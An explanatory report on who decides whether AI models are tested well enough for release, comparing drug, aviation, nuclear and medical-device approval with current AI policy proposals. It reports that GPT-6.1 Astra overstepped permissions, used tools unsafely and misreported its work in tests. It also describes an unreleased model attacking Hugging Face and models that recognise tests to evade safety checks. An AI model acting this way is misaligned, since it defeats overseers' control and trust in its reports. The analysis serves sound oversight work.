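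OpenAI's estimate shows how much a developer can measure, but it covers only what people typed, not what happened to them afterwards or whether the chatbot helped or harmed them. Close monitoring also intrudes on privacy. Some business customers pay for the developer to keep no record of their conversations, and a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how others use them.

Outsiders depend on the company to report honestly what it sees. In October 2023, California suspended the permits of Cruise, another robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet. The state said Cruise had not at first shown officials the part of the video showing the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report.

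### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its policy "iterative deployment". It argues that no laboratory can foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a model, so the company has to learn from real use. It also says that releasing gradually stronger models gives the public and governments time to adapt, whereas keeping them secret would end in a sudden jump. The GPT-4o case supports the first claim, since users exposed a fault within two days that months of preparation had missed. It supports the policy as a whole less strongly, because a simple test could have found the fault and some OpenAI staff had sensed it.

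One objection to staged release is that early users bear the risk for everyone who comes later. Volunteers in a phase 1 drug trial do too, but they have agreed to it and doctors monitor them. A developer can reduce the unfairness by telling the first group what it is testing, leaving out people who are likely to be badly hurt, and helping anyone who is hurt. None of these steps protects people who aren't users, such as Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in 2018.

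Each stage will miss a harm that takes longer to appear than the stage lasts. If access had widened every month, three larger groups would have received the hepatitis drug fialuridine before the first liver failed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues ask for real-world trials of effects on mental health, with "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". A developer unwilling to wait could keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old model for a year while everyone else moves to the new one. This would not prevent a slow harm, but it would provide the comparison needed to detect it. It would be hard with a product that changes every few weeks, and some of the group would use a rival's chatbot anyway.

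Competition makes the stages shorter still. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A company that waits three months for slow harms to appear may lose its customers to one that does not. Companies do sometimes hold a model back anyway. A few weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). But a company can rewrite its own stopping rule when a rival releases something better, and in California a regulator, not Waymo, took the robotaxis off the freeway in November.

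## Who decides that the tests are good enough

A drug company has to convince a government agency that its tests are good enough, while a developer of general-purpose AI mostly decides for itself. In December 2024 Microsoft began asking outside experts how eight fields decide this, and Benamouzig and Carpenter wrote the case study on pharmaceuticals. According to Microsoft's 2025 summary, aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict tests before release, which give strong assurance but cost a lot and adapt slowly. Cybersecurity and bank supervision are more flexible, and often use tests to find weak points rather than as a condition of doing business. For genome editing and nanotechnology, the experts found it hard to set limits on risk before someone applies the technology to a particular use.

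Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in how strict AI rules become. Its grouping is still useful, but the four strict fields differ greatly in what a company has to prove and to whom.

### How drug approval began

In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell, but it did not test for toxicity, and no law required it to do so. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

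The next year, Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. However, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety data were poor. She kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 children worldwide. A small number of these children were American, because the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, who passed them on to nearly 20,000 patients in what the company called a trial.

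In 1962 Congress ended the automatic approvals. Since then a company has needed the FDA's explicit approval, and has had to show that a drug works, not only that it is safe. The law also tightened the rules for trials, so companies could no longer hand out unapproved drugs as freely.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that a regulator's power to refuse a product also improves the tests. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would collect on its own, so the company runs more trials and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A company with other drugs in development also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. On Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Carpenter adds that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomised trials, and doctors and patients would know less about which drugs work.

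The FDA has less power over a company once it has approved the company's drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. This matters because the FDA sometimes approves a drug on a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter is open to more approvals of this kind if someone follows them up.

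### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. In physical tests, the manufacturer bends a wing until it bears one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and shows that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. Engineers cannot test directly for failures that should happen less than once in a billion flying hours, so they analyse how each part could fail and how the failures could combine.

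The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough specialists to check all this work, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check much of it on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft best, but their employer wants the aircraft finished.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing first planned for MCAS to move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised this to 2.5 degrees after test flights. Some of the FAA officials assessing the system did not learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result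 catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. The FAA then estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people.

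Delegation did not cause all of this, since the FAA itself made the decision after the first crash. But the case shows that even when a reviewer can refuse approval, a review can fail if the company changes the product after the reviewer has examined it or withholds an unfavourable test result. Both could easily happen with an AI model, which a developer can alter in an afternoon. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the employees who act for it.

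### Nuclear safety cases

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear power station writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough to run. Operators rely on this argument because nobody would deliberately melt down a full-size plant to test its safety systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines the safety case and can withhold permission to start or continue running the plant.

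The evidence comes from many partial tests. Between 1978 and 1985, for example, engineers in Idaho repeatedly cut off the cooling of a small experimental reactor. They compared the results with computer models' predictions, then used the models to predict what a large reactor would do. Other engineers work out how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and combine these rates to estimate the chance of a serious accident. No single test shows that the station is safe, so the regulator has to judge whether the reasoning from the tests to the conclusion is sound.

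An argument of this kind can leave out a hazard. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had defences against a tsunami of about 5.7 metres. In 2008 its operator, TEPCO, calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but it treated the figure as hypothetical and reported it to the regulator only on 7 March 2011. A tsunami of about 14 metres struck four days later and disabled the cooling systems. Japan's licensing system differed from Britain's, but a British safety case that assumed too low a wave would have failed in the same way.

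### Approval by similarity

The FDA does not always require a test of what happens to patients before it allows a medical device to be sold. A company must provide clinical evidence that a high-risk device is safe and effective. For most other devices, it can use a route called 510(k) and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. For example, the supplier of a program that sorts a hospital's letters could compare it with an older program that also ranks patients by urgency.

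*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for a registered trial behind every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and classified the main endpoint of each trial found.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the register | 12 | 0.9% |
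| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main endpoint mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy, which is useful, but the Kenyan trials of AI Consult showed that a tool can improve clinicians' decisions without clearly improving patients' health.

The number of devices with outcome evidence is probably higher than three. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open, and a trial that began after clearance would not appear there. They did not search systematically for unregistered studies, and companies may hold unpublished results. The study also did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices are held to a lower standard.

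Other counts show a similar pattern, though. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of these, 668 were cleared through the 510(k) route, and six had a reported randomised trial. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of the devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to an earlier device.

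Similarity to an earlier device is a sensible basis for approval when that device is known to work and engineers understand how the new one differs. But small losses can add up. If each of ten successive devices detects 2% fewer tumours than the one before, the tenth detects about 18% fewer than the original, although no single step looks alarming. AI developers who compare each new model only with the previous one run the same risk, and can avoid it by also comparing each model with a fixed standard.

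Abulibdeh and colleagues propose testing a device in three stages. The company would first test it on past data from varied groups of patients, then study at least 500 people in ordinary clinics around the time of clearance, and afterwards run a trial of at least 2,000 people with endpoints that matter to patients. A minimum of 2,000 looks too small for many purposes, since the second Kenyan trial had nearly 9,700 patients and it was still unclear whether AI Consult helped them.

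### Who decides about AI today

A developer does not need government approval to release a general-purpose model in the United States or the European Union. The developer runs its tests, compares the results with its own standards and decides whether to release the model.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest known case of internal tests stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Wall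 Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say which ones.

The model had also improved at persisting when a task became difficult. This persistence may have contributed to the problem, because an agent that refuses to give up has more reason to go beyond its instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

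A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had reached a different decision about GPT-6 Astra. In August it paused parts of its work on the model because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI later released the model with restrictions on hacking, despite its "critical" rating, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI says it also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of such models.

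The two decisions may be consistent. Restricting access can keep a dangerous ability away from most users, but it doesn't protect a trusted user whose agent misreports its own work. Still, OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result in both cases. The shelving shows that a company can hold back its own product at some loss to itself, but one case gives little idea of how often it would.

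The US government has a limited part in deciding whether the tests are good enough, because its review is voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump told agencies in an executive order of 2 June 2026 to set up a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

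The EU has stronger powers, mostly for use after release. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

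Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so.

### Proposals for outside review

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, asked the US Senate in 2023 for a system in which developers of widely used models would have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, much as drug companies do. He wants it to be mandatory, transparent and independent of both the government and the companies. Hinton similarly called for an FDA-like process in October 2026.

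In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would review leading models for up to 30 days before release. Its template was FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the method had been shown to work, models would have to pass before deployment in the United States. Marcus welcomed both the proposal and the choice of template in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

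Several bills in Congress would change who decides. One is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before release and again after substantial changes, which addresses one of the failures in the 737 MAX case. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace a government review.

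Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers. The department could block a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

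| Proposal | Who would review the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Independent experts | A body modelled on the FDA |
| Hassabis | A standards body, for up to 30 days | At first only the developer; later the standards body |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, for 30 days or, with an extension, 60 | The NSA, if it finishes in time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
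| AI Kill Switch Act | No review before release | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |

The consequence of missing a review deadline matters as much as the length of the review. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. American drug law worked similarly from 1938 to 1962, and thalidomide stayed off the market partly because the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, could restart the review period. Under such rules, a short deadline protects developers from an agency that delays everything, but it favours release whenever the agency is understaffed.

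The burden of proof also differs. Drug law requires the company to show that its product is safe, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to show that a model is dangerous. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would probably not meet that standard, so the developer of such a model would still decide whether to release it. A high threshold suits Anthropic, which would be subject to the law it has drafted, but a court would also offer some protection against a government that blocked a model for political reasons.

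The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. As drafted, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An unreleased model carried out the attack during a test, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

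None of these bills was law by the start of December 2026. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell had already published a framework that includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). But a Republican president can veto bills that Congress passes, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

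Congress also has to decide whether states may require more. As introduced, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell set out what approval regulation needs in order to work and compare this with frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. A drug regulator knows what the product is, because a molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. It also knows which company is responsible, can see that a trial is taking place, and has a fairly good list of what can go wrong. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and have standard ways to measure it.

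Developers and their customers keep changing AI models, so it is hard to say when a model becomes a new product. If every change needed approval, the regulator could not keep up, but if few did, companies could make important changes without review. These changes also make evidence harder to combine. A regulator can pool thousands of patients' experiences of one drug, but an incident with one version of a model may reveal little about another.

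The list of possible harms is also incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell describe two kinds of unknown harm: those that people can name but cannot assign a probability to, and those that nobody has yet imagined. Red teaming helps with both only to the extent that testers can imagine what might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

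Carpenter and Ezell share METR's concern that a model can be dangerous before its release, for instance if someone steals it, so they raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or data centres.

Some of these problems look more manageable because training a leading model takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and the firms that supply the computing could report large training runs. The bills in Congress use this to define whom they cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Cheaper training methods and small companies that modify published models would weaken such thresholds.

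Oversight also takes people. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that banks report hundreds of figures to the agencies every quarter. Nothing similar exists for AI. They suggest that governments learn from weaker rules first, while testing methods improve, but they do not rule out approval regulation. Their suggestion is reasonable if society can recover from the harms in the meantime, but it will not reassure people who expect a catastrophe soon.

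### A safety case for an AI model

A regulator that cannot specify the right tests in advance could ask the developer for a safety case instead. The developer would have to explain why its evidence supports release, and the reviewer would look for gaps.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer might make in an AI safety case: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the easiest to support with today's tests. Once a model has the dangerous ability, as GPT-6 Astra does with hacking, the developer has to rely on safeguards or the model's good behaviour instead.

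A safety case can combine several pieces of evidence that would be weak alone. Suppose that a safe model always passes a benchmark, a red-team campaign and an examination of its internal workings, while an unsafe one passes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. If the results are independent, an unsafe model passes all three with a probability of

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, or about 8%.

A reviewer who began with even odds would then put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 8% too. But suppose that one unsafe model in ten can recognise tests and get through all three checks. The probability that an unsafe model passes becomes

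0.1 + 0.9 × 1/12 = 17.5%,

and the reviewer should put the chance that this model is unsafe at about 15%, nearly twice as high. More checks of the same kind could never bring it below about 9%. The developer would need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model, such as limits on what it can reach.

These probabilities are invented, and the main weakness of the approach is that nobody has real ones. Nuclear engineers know roughly how often a pump fails because thousands of pumps have run for decades. There are no comparable figures for how often a filter fails against attackers who learn from each attempt, or how often a model misbehaves in new situations. An AI safety case would therefore rest more on judgement than a nuclear one does, and a reviewer could reasonably reject it for that reason.

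A developer writing its own safety case may also set out to prove what it already believes. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably caused the fire. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, was supposed to check the work, but Haddon-Cave found it too compliant. A reviewer of AI safety cases would need enough time and access to run its own tests, and the power to refuse a release when the developer's argument failed.
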